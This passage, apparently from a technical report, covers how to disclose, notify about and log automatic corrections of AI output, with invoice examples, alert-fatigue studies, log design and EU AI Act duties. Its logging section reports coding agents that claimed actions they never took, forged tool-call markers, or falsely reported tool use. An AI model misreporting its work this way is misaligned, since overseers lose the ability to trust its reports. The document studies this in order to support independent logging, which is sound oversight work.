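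No published experiment seems to have compared hidden and disclosed corrections using the same results. The 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate mostly tested citations, explanations, expressions of uncertainty and general warnings, and none made this comparison. In one, a standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no detectable effect on whether medical students followed its advice. In another study, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people find errors. This suggests, though only indirectly, that a specific notice of correction could do better than a general warning.

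A direct test could use invoices. Each participant reviews 100 invoices that an AI tool has copied into a table, and decides whether to pay each one or send it back. They can open the original scan to check, but this takes time. The researchers assign each person at random to one of three displays:

- only the final table
- the table with a notice on each corrected invoice
- the table with the notice, the raw output and a description of the change

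The experiment also needs two versions of the tool. Both repair 40 of the 100 invoices, but one gets 4 of those repairs wrong and the other gets 20 wrong. All the other invoices are right. Everyone using the same version gets the same final results, so any difference between the displays must come from the disclosure.

The researchers measure trust by asking people how many of the next 100 invoices would be wrong. They measure reliance by payments and checking by opened scans. They measure error detection by comparing the share of wrong invoices that people send back with the share of right ones they send back.

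If seeing corrections unfairly lowers trust, people who see notices from the better tool will expect many more than 4 errors and will send back good invoices. If it makes trust match reliability, their error estimates will move toward 4 for the better tool and 20 for the worse one. An experiment with only the worse tool could not distinguish these effects, because a general loss of trust would look like an accurate judgment of that tool.

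Both tools produce 40 notices, so people could not tell the tools apart by counting them. They would have to examine the repairs or open the scans. If only the third display improved their estimates, that would show that the content of a disclosure matters more than its presence.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose people catch 40% of wrong repairs without notices and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 50%. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of judgments of wrong repairs needed for each display is roughly:

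(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

With the better tool, each person judges only 4 wrong repairs, so this would take 96 people per display if every judgment were independent. But one person's judgments tend to be similar, because some people check more carefully than others. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgments, about 150 people per display is more realistic. Three displays would then need about 450 people for the better tool alone, slightly more than Shi and colleagues recruited.

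The order of the invoices also matters, because a notice might help only with the next invoice or two if vigilance fades after one success. The researchers should place some wrong repairs soon after another notice and others after a long run of invoices without one. They could also make the tool worse halfway through for some participants, to test the masking argument that people take longer to notice a decline when corrections are hidden.

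## Which corrections to show, and to whom

Developers can't wait for that experiment. When software finds a fault in a model's output, it has four main options:

- correct the result and log the change
- correct the result and notify someone
- propose a correction and ask before making it
- refuse the result

Suppose a model reads an invoice and reports a total of $600, but the line items add up to $1,100. The software could change the total to $1,100 and either save both figures in a log or tell the clerk who pays the bill. It could also ask the clerk which total is right, or return the invoice as unreadable. The $600 total may be correct, because the supplier may have given a $500 credit that isn't a line item.

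### The case for each response

Developers who silently repair output want their product to keep working. Atallah asks why they accept models that routinely break JSON when they would never tolerate a payment service that failed 2% of the time. A typical repair adds less than a millisecond, and Atallah estimates that cutting the defect rate from 2% to 1% halves the resulting bugs and support tickets. Most users can't do anything about a missing bracket, so telling them about it would waste their time. But that estimate assumes the repairs are correct. If a repair is wrong, the support ticket still comes, but only after someone notices the consequences, such as missing money.

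With a notice, the user gets the result immediately and can still object. This works well when the user has information the software lacks, as the clerk might about the credit. It's useless if a payment program sends the money before anyone reads the notice.

It is safer for a tool to ask before making a change that is hard to reverse. Excel, for example, warns users before it converts data in certain files. According to Microsoft's *Data import and analysis options in Excel*, the warning appears by default and lists the conversions Excel is about to make, such as turning 00123 into 123. The user probably knows whether 00123 is a quantity or a product code, which Excel can't determine.

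Questions take more of people's time than notices, and the software needs a default for when nobody answers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai hospital where software checks each prescription. If a doctor disputes certain warnings while a pharmacist is online, the pharmacist has 30 seconds to respond before the system lets the prescription through. The pharmacist ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 cases (21%). When the reviewer is too busy to answer, a question with that default has the same effect as a notice.

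Refusing a faulty result puts pressure on whoever can fix the source of the fault. As Thomson and Schinazi point out, if most programs reject faulty messages, a new program that sends them fails at once and its developers have to fix it. Refusal is also the right response to the truncated invoice, because no repair program can recover the missing lines. But the user gets nothing, even when the fault was trivial.

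### A simple rule for notices

One way to choose between logging and notifying is to compare what a notice saves with what it costs. As an illustration, notify if:

(chance the correction is wrong) × (loss if it is accepted) × (chance a notified reader catches it) > cost of interrupting

Suppose a wrong correction costs $500, a notified reader catches half of the wrong ones, and each notice takes $1 worth of the reader's time. If 4% of corrections are wrong, a notice saves an average of 0.04 × $500 × 0.5 = $10, so it is well worth sending. If only 0.01% are wrong, it saves 2.5 cents, and the software should log the change without sending a notice. The break-even point is 0.4%, or one wrong correction in 250.

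The third factor should be how much a notice raises the chance of catching the error, since some readers would catch it without one. The rule also leaves out the harm done when a notice leads someone to undo a good correction.

More importantly, it leaves out the option of refusing. At a 4% error rate, logging alone leads to an average loss of $20 per correction. Notifying costs $11, because readers still miss half of the wrong corrections and each notice costs $1. If a clerk can enter the invoice correctly by hand for $6, refusing the result is cheaper than either.

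### When nobody knows the chance of error

The rule's weak point is its first number. Developers can estimate it for form repairs by taking thousands of valid records, removing brackets and commas, and checking whether the repair program restores the originals. This takes little work, but the estimate will be too optimistic if real faults include truncation and the artificial ones don't.

For content corrections, someone has to compare each change with the source. If a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen corrections and finds none wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After 300 checks without an error, the upper limit is 1%, which is above the break-even point in the example. Lowering the limit to 0.4% would take about 750 checks without an error.

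An average can also mislead, because a corrector may be excellent at correcting sums and poor at correcting surnames. The developer therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of change. The software's confidence scores may not be a reliable substitute, since the program Dip and colleagues used to repair database counts marked many wrong repairs as verified.

The answer often doesn't depend on a precise estimate. If a wrong correction loses only $2, the other numbers in the example put the break-even error rate at 100%, so a notice can never save more than it costs. If it loses $50,000, the break-even rate is one in 25,000, and few developers could show that their content corrections are that reliable. The estimate matters most between these extremes, where it seems sensible to notify people of content corrections until enough checks show that the notices are unnecessary.

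### What a useful notice contains

A useful notice includes the original value, the new value, the reason for the change and a way to undo it. For the invoice, it could read "Total changed from $600 to $1,100 because the line items add up to $1,100", with one button to open the scan and another to restore the $600.

A clerk who sees the original figure may recognize it as the price after the credit. The reason given for the correction shows what the software checked, and so what it may have overlooked. If the software has already scheduled a payment of $1,100, the undo button should change the payment as well as the number on the screen, or the software should warn the clerk that it can't.

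A notice that reads "1 value corrected" mentions only that a correction happened. Such bare mentions did little to inform readers of coding agents' reports, and general warnings are even less specific. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people to write paragraphs of political opinion and then edit AI versions until these reflected their views. The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. Readers judged the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, an effect most writers said they didn't want.

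In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing and again before choosing between the AI's version and their own. One pop-up warned that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred the AI's version.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk probably doesn't explain why people accept the text. But a writer can believe a generic warning about the risk and still not see which sentence makes them sound extreme. The result is good evidence against generic warnings, but not much evidence for or against a notice that identifies the change.

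### Four forms of notice

Tracked changes show each deletion and insertion, and suit people editing their own text. *TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a writing tool that shows the original beside a version with the AI's proposed edits highlighted. Users can accept or alter the edits, and can restore earlier versions. Twelve students rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.75 for Google Docs with the Gemini assistant, though the sample is very small.

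The tool's highlighting of AI edits helps only the people who see it. When eight researchers used the tool for two months to write documents together, one found it hard to tell AI text from human text in sections a colleague had written. Presumably the colleague had already accepted the edits and the highlighting was gone.

An inline mark, such as a colored cell, stays next to the corrected value and can open the full notice. It works well for an invoice or a short table, but in a large spreadsheet it may go unseen among thousands of rows, as can the errors that Abeysooriya and colleagues describe. The software should therefore also show the number of corrected cells and let the reader filter for them. Exporting the table to a plain-text file can also remove the marks.

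A summary at the end of a task replaces many interruptions with one. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said doctors would really appreciate a single alert when all the blood tests they had ordered were back. Clinicians in the same study typically dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart, because they were thinking about something else. But a summary comes too late to stop a payment the agent made halfway through the task. It's also safer for the surrounding software to compile the list of corrections than to rely on the agent to keep track of them.

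Programs that use the result need a flag in the data itself:

```
{"total": 1100, "corrected": true,
 "original": 600, "reason": "sum_of_lines"}
```

A payment program could use flags to hold every invoice whose total the software had changed by more than $100, and a truncation flag could stop the next program from treating half a customer list as complete. A flag interrupts nobody, so under the rule nearly every correction deserves one. But the receiving program has to be built to read flags, and if the schema doesn't allow the extra fields, a library such as json_repair may remove the flag as an error.

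Different people may need to see the same correction in different forms. The clerk needs to know that the total on this invoice changed. The developer needs to know that the model got 3% of totals wrong this week, up from 1%, and would learn little from a pop-up about each correction. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), a review, similarly recommends removing low-value hospital alerts and sending the rest to people according to their roles.

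### Too many alerts

People who are shown corrections may stop reading the notices. Medicine has the most evidence on this, because prescribing software has warned clinicians about dangerous drugs for decades. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

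Override rates can be even higher for allergy alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at one Alabama hospital in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. Many of the overrides were probably right, since only 9.7% of the alerts were about the exact drug recorded as the allergen, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital might be able to suppress 52–70% of the alerts safely.

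A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, in which people ignore alerts because they get too many, or too many irrelevant ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure it. They propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also suggest that similar override rates for every type of alert would point to fatigue. The Alabama hospital fits that description, since clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

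Clinicians accept narrower alerts much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 of these alerts (63%), and the rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign of growing fatigue. They also seem to have used judgment, accepting 40% of the alerts for patients who had used such painkillers before and 96% of the rest.

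Frequent approval requests in coding tools look more like the allergy alerts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

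Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers weren't risking their own code. Still, the decline matters for the notification rule, which is based on readers catching half of wrong corrections. If they catch only 13.6%, a notice about a correction with a 4% chance of error saves $2.72 on average instead of $10. If they catch 5%, it saves $1, which only covers the interruption. An unnecessary notice may cost more than the dollar of time it takes, because it can make readers less likely to catch the next error.

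Software can require a response, but it should do so rarely. At the Shanghai hospital, 1% of flagged prescriptions were stopped when the doctor got only a reminder, 54% when the doctor had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 97% when the system required a revision. The hospital chose the alert level based on the type of problem, so the differences aren't due to the level alone, and the 97% mostly reflects that doctors had no choice.

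The hospital's experience also suggests that people can heed warnings even when there are many of them. In April 2024, its pharmacists revised the dosage rules for a children's nasal spray, and the number of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose rose from 2–4 a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, 85% of the prescriptions with wrong-dose flags did not go ahead. It probably helped that a wrong dose is specific and easy to fix.

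Showing a change clearly doesn't ensure that people look at it. Many of the students who used TreeWriter said they often accepted edits without close inspection, although the tool showed them the original and asked for confirmation every time. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many bad edits got through. A developer can measure this by planting a few wrong corrections in test documents and counting how many the reviewers catch, ideally both at the start and late in a long session.

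## What a correction log must record

Some wrong corrections will get past reviewers even when the software marks them clearly. When one causes trouble months later, somebody has to reconstruct it from a log. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), a draft international standard on logging, acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log" until a system is running. Corrections are easier to plan for than most events because an auditor's questions about them are fairly predictable.

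### The fields, and one complete record

Suppose a company has paid 445 dollars on invoice A-118, the bill for 1,100 dollars whose item list broke off after three of its five lines. The supplier complains, and an auditor asks:

- What did the model write, and what did the payment program receive?
- What changed the output, and why?
- Which model wrote it?
- When did this happen, and to which request?
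- Who knew about the correction at the time?

To answer these, the auditor needs the raw output, the corrected output, the corrector and its version, the rule or reason, the model version, the time, a request identifier and a note of who was told. Two more fields cost little and help with this kind of fault: the provider's label for why the model stopped, and a reference to the scanned invoice. With invented names and numbers, the record could look like this:

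```
record:            20418
request_id:        req-7f31c2
time:              2026-10-06T09:14:22.308Z
source:            scan 5521
model:             example-model, version 2026-08-20
stop_reason:       length
raw_output:        {"invoice": "A-118", "lines": [
                     {"item": "paper", "amount": 40},
                     {"item": "toner", "amount": 95},
                     {"item": "chair", "amount": 310}
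corrected_output:  {"invoice": "A-118", "lines": [
                     {"item": "paper", "amount": 40},
                     {"item": "toner", "amount": 95},
                     {"item": "chair", "amount": 310}]}
corrector:         bracket-repair, version 2.4.1
rule:              close_open_brackets
told:              payment program (flag "corrected"); no person
```

The stop reason and the rule explain most of the case: the reply reached its length limit, and the repair program closed the list anyway. The payment program received a flag and paid regardless, so the auditor should check that program next. The record can't show that a desk and a lamp are missing, because the model stopped before writing them, so the auditor has to open the scan to find that out.

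Each field answers something that the others can't, or can answer only with extra work:

| If this is missing | Nobody can establish |
|---|---|
| Raw output | whether the program only added brackets, or also deleted a half-written fourth item |
| Corrected output | what the payment program acted on, unless someone can rerun the same version of the repair |
| Corrector and version | which program to fix, and which other invoices the same bug affected |
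| Rule or reason | why the program made the change, except by comparing the two texts |
| Model version | whether a model update, or a substitute model, caused the fault |
| Stop reason | whether the model reached its limit or just forgot the brackets |
| Time | whether the correction came before the payment, or before a software update |
| Request identifier | which payment the record belongs to |
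| Source | what the right result would have been |
| Who was told | whether a clerk ignored a warning or never received one |

A correction log must record times precisely enough to put events in order. If a company pays invoices within a second of reading them, a log that records only the minute can't show whether a correction came before the payment. The ISO/IEC draft calls for timestamps as precise as the type of event requires, and for a way to determine the time zone.

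If the software calls the model again, every attempt needs its own record under the same request identifier. Otherwise the log will contain only the output that passed.

### Why the model should not write the log

An agent already describes its work, so the easiest log to produce would be one the agent writes itself. In TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development platform Quarterback, describes how a similar approach went wrong.

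The system was a coding agent that worked in long sessions. To save space, software replaced its finished steps with short summaries. After many summaries, the agent began to report actions it had not taken. For example, when asked to close issue #377 (an entry in a list of bugs and tasks), it replied that the issue was closed, although it had called no tool and the issue was still open. The developers suspected that the summaries no longer distinguished what the agent had done from what it had only described, so they had the software add a text marker to each summarized turn, naming the tools the agent had called.

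The agent then started writing the markers itself, again without calling any tool. Its false markers went into the next summaries, where they looked the same as real ones and gave the model more examples to copy. According to Cavale, the fix that worked was to take evidence of tool calls from the separate channel through which software runs the tools, because the model can't create an entry there just by writing text.

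Cavale doesn't name the system or say how often this happened, and no fuller technical account seems to be public, so this is an anecdote. But it is not surprising for a model to copy a pattern from its own history. JetBrains' *When Tool Calling Becomes an Addiction* (2025) describes an agent whose history of more than 100 messages reinforced a pattern of tool calls. When the developers asked the model for a summary, it kept calling tools. They then put the whole history into a single message as material to summarize, and the model wrote the summary.

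*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* provides firmer evidence. In 469 runs, proprietary models gave a wrong answer without calling a tool. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start. A log compiled from the models' text would therefore list hundreds of tool calls that never happened.

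The models were only part of the problem. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. To tell whether the model or the software failed, an auditor needs log entries from the code that runs the tool, because the code that reads the model's text may never pass on the tool request.

Models also differ in whether they report their tool use accurately. *How do you know an LLM actually used its tools* reports 148 informal experiments on five models. Qwen3 claimed to have used tools when it hadn't, while the Llama models and Kimi K2 passed. Choosing a model that passes isn't enough, because a gateway may substitute another one.

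Software outside the model can record only what it handles. With the rigged calculator, it could save both the tool's 57 and the reply's 15, and comparing them would expose the correction. It can't save a correction made inside a reasoning trace that the provider withholds, or determine why the model replied with 15. If the model gives a reason, the software can log it, but in a field labeled as the model's statement and separate from what the software observed.

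### Append-only storage and hash chains

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. In append-only storage, programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. An administrator may be able to turn this protection off, so many logs also use hash chaining, which makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. A widely used one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, and its designers intended that nobody could feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the one before:

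hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two texts, and H is the hash function.

In a toy version, each entry is a payment, and H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the payment and keeps the last three digits. Starting from 0, payments of 445, 200 and 310 give fingerprints of 445, 995 and 155. If someone later changes the first payment to 1,100, the fingerprints become 100, 300 and 610, and an auditor who wrote down 155 will see that something has changed. The toy function is easy to cheat, because also changing the last payment to 855 brings the final fingerprint back to 155. SHA-256 is meant to make such adjustments impossible in practice.

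The auditor must keep a recent fingerprint somewhere the log's owner can't access. Otherwise, the owner could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the most recent entries, and the chain would still look consistent. If the owner sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every evening, the owner can change only the entries added since then without being detected.

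Chaining protects an entry only once it is in the log. If the repair program closes the brackets on invoice A-118 and writes no entry, the next entry links to the previous one and the chain has no gap. If a badly placed logging program saves the repaired text in the raw output field, the chain preserves that mistake. The ISO/IEC draft describes integrity checking as making sure that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering, but chaining helps only with tampering.

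A developer can also check for missing entries by comparing the number of model calls in the log with the number on the provider's bill. A daily test can send a reply with a known missing bracket through the system and confirm that the right entry appears, with the original text in the right field. This test would catch the badly placed logging program on its first day.

The repair program can also write its entry before it passes the result on, and hold the result if it can't write the entry. The product will then stop whenever the log's storage fills up. A payment department might accept that, but the developer of a customer chatbot probably wouldn't. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to specify how a system handles such failures, and gives overloaded log memory as an example.

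### Alarms on correction rates

Developers can also use the log to set an alarm on the correction rate. A common way to do this is to take the normal rate, *p*, and add three standard errors for a period with *n* outputs:

limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

In the earlier example, the corrector acted on 450 of 10,000 outputs, so *p* is 0.045. The standard error is about 0.0021 and the limit is about 0.051. When the model gets worse and corrections rise to 950, the rate is 0.095, which is 24 standard errors above normal. The alarm goes off even though users still see the same 50 faults.

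The decline would take slightly longer to detect in a smaller product. With 200 outputs a day, the limit is 8.9%, so the alarm goes off at 18 corrections. After the decline, an average day has 19, and the alarm would go off on about two days out of three. Users would still see about one fault a day.

Calculating the rate of corrections requires both the log of corrections and the total number of outputs, including those that needed no repair.

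A single overall correction rate can hide the most dangerous changes. Suppose the rule that closes cut-off lists normally makes 5 of the 450 corrections in a period, and this rises to 40. The total rises to 485, still below the overall limit of 512, but a separate alarm for that rule would go off at 12. The formula is only rough for counts this small, and chance alone would set off this alarm about once in 180 periods, compared with once in 740 for a common fault. Recording the rule and model version with each correction makes separate alarms possible.

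A developer should calculate the normal correction rate from a fixed period in which someone checked the results. If a developer with 10,000 outputs a week recalculates the normal rate every week, the limit based on it will rise whenever corrections do. A correction rate that rises by 0.3 points a week will then never exceed the limit, even though it goes from 4.5% to 7.5% in ten weeks.

A sudden fall should also trigger an alarm, at 3.9% in this example. The model may have improved, but the corrector or the logging may have stopped working.

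The formula assumes that faults occur independently, but they often don't. One customer who uploads 300 unusually long invoices in an afternoon could trigger the alarm without any change in the model. A developer can reduce such false alarms by basing the limit on how much the rate has varied from day to day.

### What current standards and products keep

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for the data that software records about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for the span, or record, of a call to a model. The recommended fields include the model that responded, an identifier for the response and the reason the model stopped. For invoice A-118, the stop reason would be "length", so even a log that left out the reply's text could show that the reply was cut off.

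The conventions keep the text out of the log by default. Developers can choose to record the model's output and the arguments and results of tool calls, but this may not capture the raw output. The application can record only what reaches it, so if a gateway has already added missing closing brackets, the application will log the repaired text as the model's own.

Even without a gateway, the log may not match what the model wrote. Developers can attach a hook, their own code that receives messages before they are logged, and if it alters them, the log should keep the altered version. Logging software may also shorten long messages while preserving the JSON structure. An auditor who finds three items in such a log would have to check the stop reason to learn whether the model or the logging software cut the list short. The field for a tool's result applies only to successful calls, so whatever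 a failed call returned before a retry has to be recorded elsewhere.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls and tool calls have no fields for a corrected output, what corrected it, or the rule applied. Developers can add their own fields, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them. The standard names could also still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21.

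Formal standards are not ready either. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. Listings for the two drafts give European publication dates in mid-2027.

The ISO/IEC draft describes log entries with a time, a source, a type of event and the data. That structure could hold every field in the invoice record. The draft has headings for software errors, unusual inputs and user requests, but none for corrections. It defines a software error as an erroneous result from the use of a software product, which would cover a missing bracket. But which events go into the log depends mainly on risk, so a company that considered bracket repair harmless could probably justify leaving it out.

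The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), comes closer to covering corrections. It includes changes to the data a system is processing among the events a log can record, and a correction is such a change. But its examples are things like sensor readings and data quality measures, so it may not have been written with repaired output in mind. Its definition of an event also covers an expected change that doesn't happen, which would include a tool call that the model requested but the software never ran.

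For the purposes of the EU's AI Act, the draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail to check that it was working as intended. It's hard to see how anyone could do this for invoice A-118 without a record of the repair.

The audit log described in UiPath's *Auditing LLM interactions* covers a service that extracts data from documents. It saves the model's raw response before any repair, along with the prompt, model version and file name, but it leaves out the input and output of any post-processing. An auditor could therefore see that the model's list stopped at the chair, but not what the software did next. LLM Gateway's log records the method of repair. The two products belong to different companies, and a developer who wants both the raw response and the repair method in one log may have to build it.

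UiPath's log also combines the several model requests that one document may need into a single entry, and administrators can turn off the saving of inputs and outputs. Entries stay visible for 60 days, and customers must export them to keep them longer. A supplier who gives customers 30 days to pay, and waits another month before chasing the missing 655 dollars, could complain just as the entry disappears. The CEN draft takes a more sensible approach to irreversible harm by requiring logs to last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

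### Storage cost, sampling and privacy

OpenTelemetry gives storage cost, privacy rules and the need for separate access controls as reasons not to record text by default. Storage cost is a good reason not to keep everything, but corrections take up little space. Suppose a full record of a model call, with the prompt and the document, takes 50 kilobytes, and a correction record takes 4. With 10,000 outputs and 450 corrections a day, full records of every call would take about 180 gigabytes a year, and the correction records would take less than 1 gigabyte.

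A developer can save space by storing the corrected output and the edit, such as "added two brackets at the end", because anyone can recover the raw text from these. This works well for a repair program that changes a few characters. If a second model rewrote the whole output, keeping both versions is simpler.

Sampling also saves space, but it suits alarms much better than investigations. If the software keeps a random tenth of all calls, the alarm limit for the 1,000 calls in the sample is 6.5%, so a rise to 9.5% would still trigger the alarm. But there is a 90% chance that the log has no record of invoice A-118. It is better to keep every correction and sample only the outputs that the corrector left unchanged. A reviewer could then check that sample for faults the corrector missed.

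To keep only the raw outputs that were corrected, the software has to choose what to keep after any correction would have taken place. Many logging systems instead decide whether to keep a record when the call begins, and OpenTelemetry's conventions specify that certain fields should be supplied at that point because they may affect the decision. Under the same conventions, a hook that uploads text to separate storage should run regardless of that decision, so a developer could use it to save every raw output for a short time and then delete those that needed no correction.

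Privacy is the more serious objection, because the raw output can be more sensitive than the corrected version. When Microsoft's service changed "Kevin" to "Jane" in the medical summary, it removed a name that may have belonged to another patient. A correction log would keep that name, attached to the wrong diagnosis. Few people need to read such text, so it makes sense to store it separately from the counts and rule names that developers see every day.

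Masking personal data can erase the evidence a correction log is meant to keep. If a tool changes "Kevin" to "Jane" and the logging software replaces every name with the word NAME, the raw and corrected outputs become identical in the log. One alternative is to replace each name with a code calculated from the name and a secret key. The two names then have different codes, so an auditor can see that the name changed without learning either one.

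A company may have to delete someone's data from an append-only log, which it has promised not to alter. The usual solution is to keep the text outside the chain and put only its fingerprint, or hash, inside, so that the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. If the text is short, such as a surname, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of common surnames and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text. After the deletion, an auditor could still establish that version 2.4.1 of the repair program changed the output for request req-7f31c2 on October 6, but no longer what the model had written.

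## What the law requires and what investigators need

Whether anyone has to keep a record like the one for invoice A-118 depends on the industry, the country and, in the European Union, the date.

Suppose a clinic uses AI software to screen job applications. A nurse's CV lists her license as valid until 14 March 2028, but a repair program can't read the date and replaces it with null. The recruiter's screen then shows "License: none", and the clinic rejects her. If the nurse complains, the clinic will need to know what the software read, what it wrote and what changed the result.

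### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes two groups of these systems. Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and Annex I covers safety components of regulated products. The clinic's screening software would very probably count as high-risk. An invoice reader normally wouldn't, so the Act's logging rules would not apply to invoice A-118.

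The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In this case the deployer is the clinic. Five provisions matter most for corrections:

| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
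| Article 13 | The provider must give deployers instructions, including the system's accuracy | same |
| Article 19 | The provider must keep the logs for at least six months | same |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer must keep the logs for at least six months | same |
| Article 73 | The provider must report serious incidents | August 2, 2026 |

The logging duties would have started in August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them because, according to its text, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come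 out.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The clinic's software could therefore go on sale in November 2027 and run for years without the required logs. If it were intended for public authorities, it would have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if its design had not changed.

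Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it, but it's unclear whom it binds yet. It covers providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on sale also seems to cover incident reporting. A cautious company might report anyway, but one that declined in December 2026 could reasonably argue that it didn't have to. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in July that the European Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73.

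### Does the Act require a record of corrections?

Under Article 12, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". They must be able to log events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and letting the deployer monitor its operation. None of these provisions mentions the correction of an output.

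A regulator and a provider could disagree about whether a correction is a "relevant" event. A software rule that marks unreadable dates as missing can keep qualified people from getting jobs, and the regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can identify this risk without a record of the changes. The provider could reply that its software converts thousands of dates a day, nearly all correctly, and that logging every conversion would make the events that matter hard to find.

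The regulator has the better argument when a correction changes content, and the provider does when it only removes a stray comma. But the Act leaves the provider to judge first which kind a correction is. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even this list doesn't include the raw output or any change to it. Article 12 therefore permits a full correction log and probably requires part of one where corrections could affect someone's safety or rights, but it doesn't expressly require any correction log.

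Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* give nearly identical rules for providers and deployers. Both groups must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties cover only what the system has recorded, so if the repair program didn't log a correction, providers and deployers have no entry to keep.

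Both duties also apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a gateway changed the nurse's date, the only record may be on the gateway company's servers, where neither the clinic nor the software provider controls it. Another article requires a provider to agree in writing with most of its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendment made breaches of that duty subject to fines. A careful provider would use this agreement to get the gateway's repair records.

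The European Commission's *Article 13* raises a different problem, because it doesn't distinguish accuracy before correction from accuracy after it. The instructions must give the accuracy that deployers can expect from the *system*, which presumably includes its corrector. In the earlier worked example, a provider could truthfully report that 0.68% of results were bad without mentioning that the model got 5% wrong. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy. A provider that knows its corrector fails on truncated lists should arguably say so, and the clinic would learn more from that than from the 0.68% figure.

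All of this information goes to the clinic. The clinic must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, but that notice needn't mention corrections. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions, though the clinic can explain only what its records show.

### Is a corrected fault reportable?

A fault that is corrected before it causes serious harm is not reportable under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, however dangerous it would have been otherwise. The article covers serious incidents, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the start of the definition: an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property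 or the environment.

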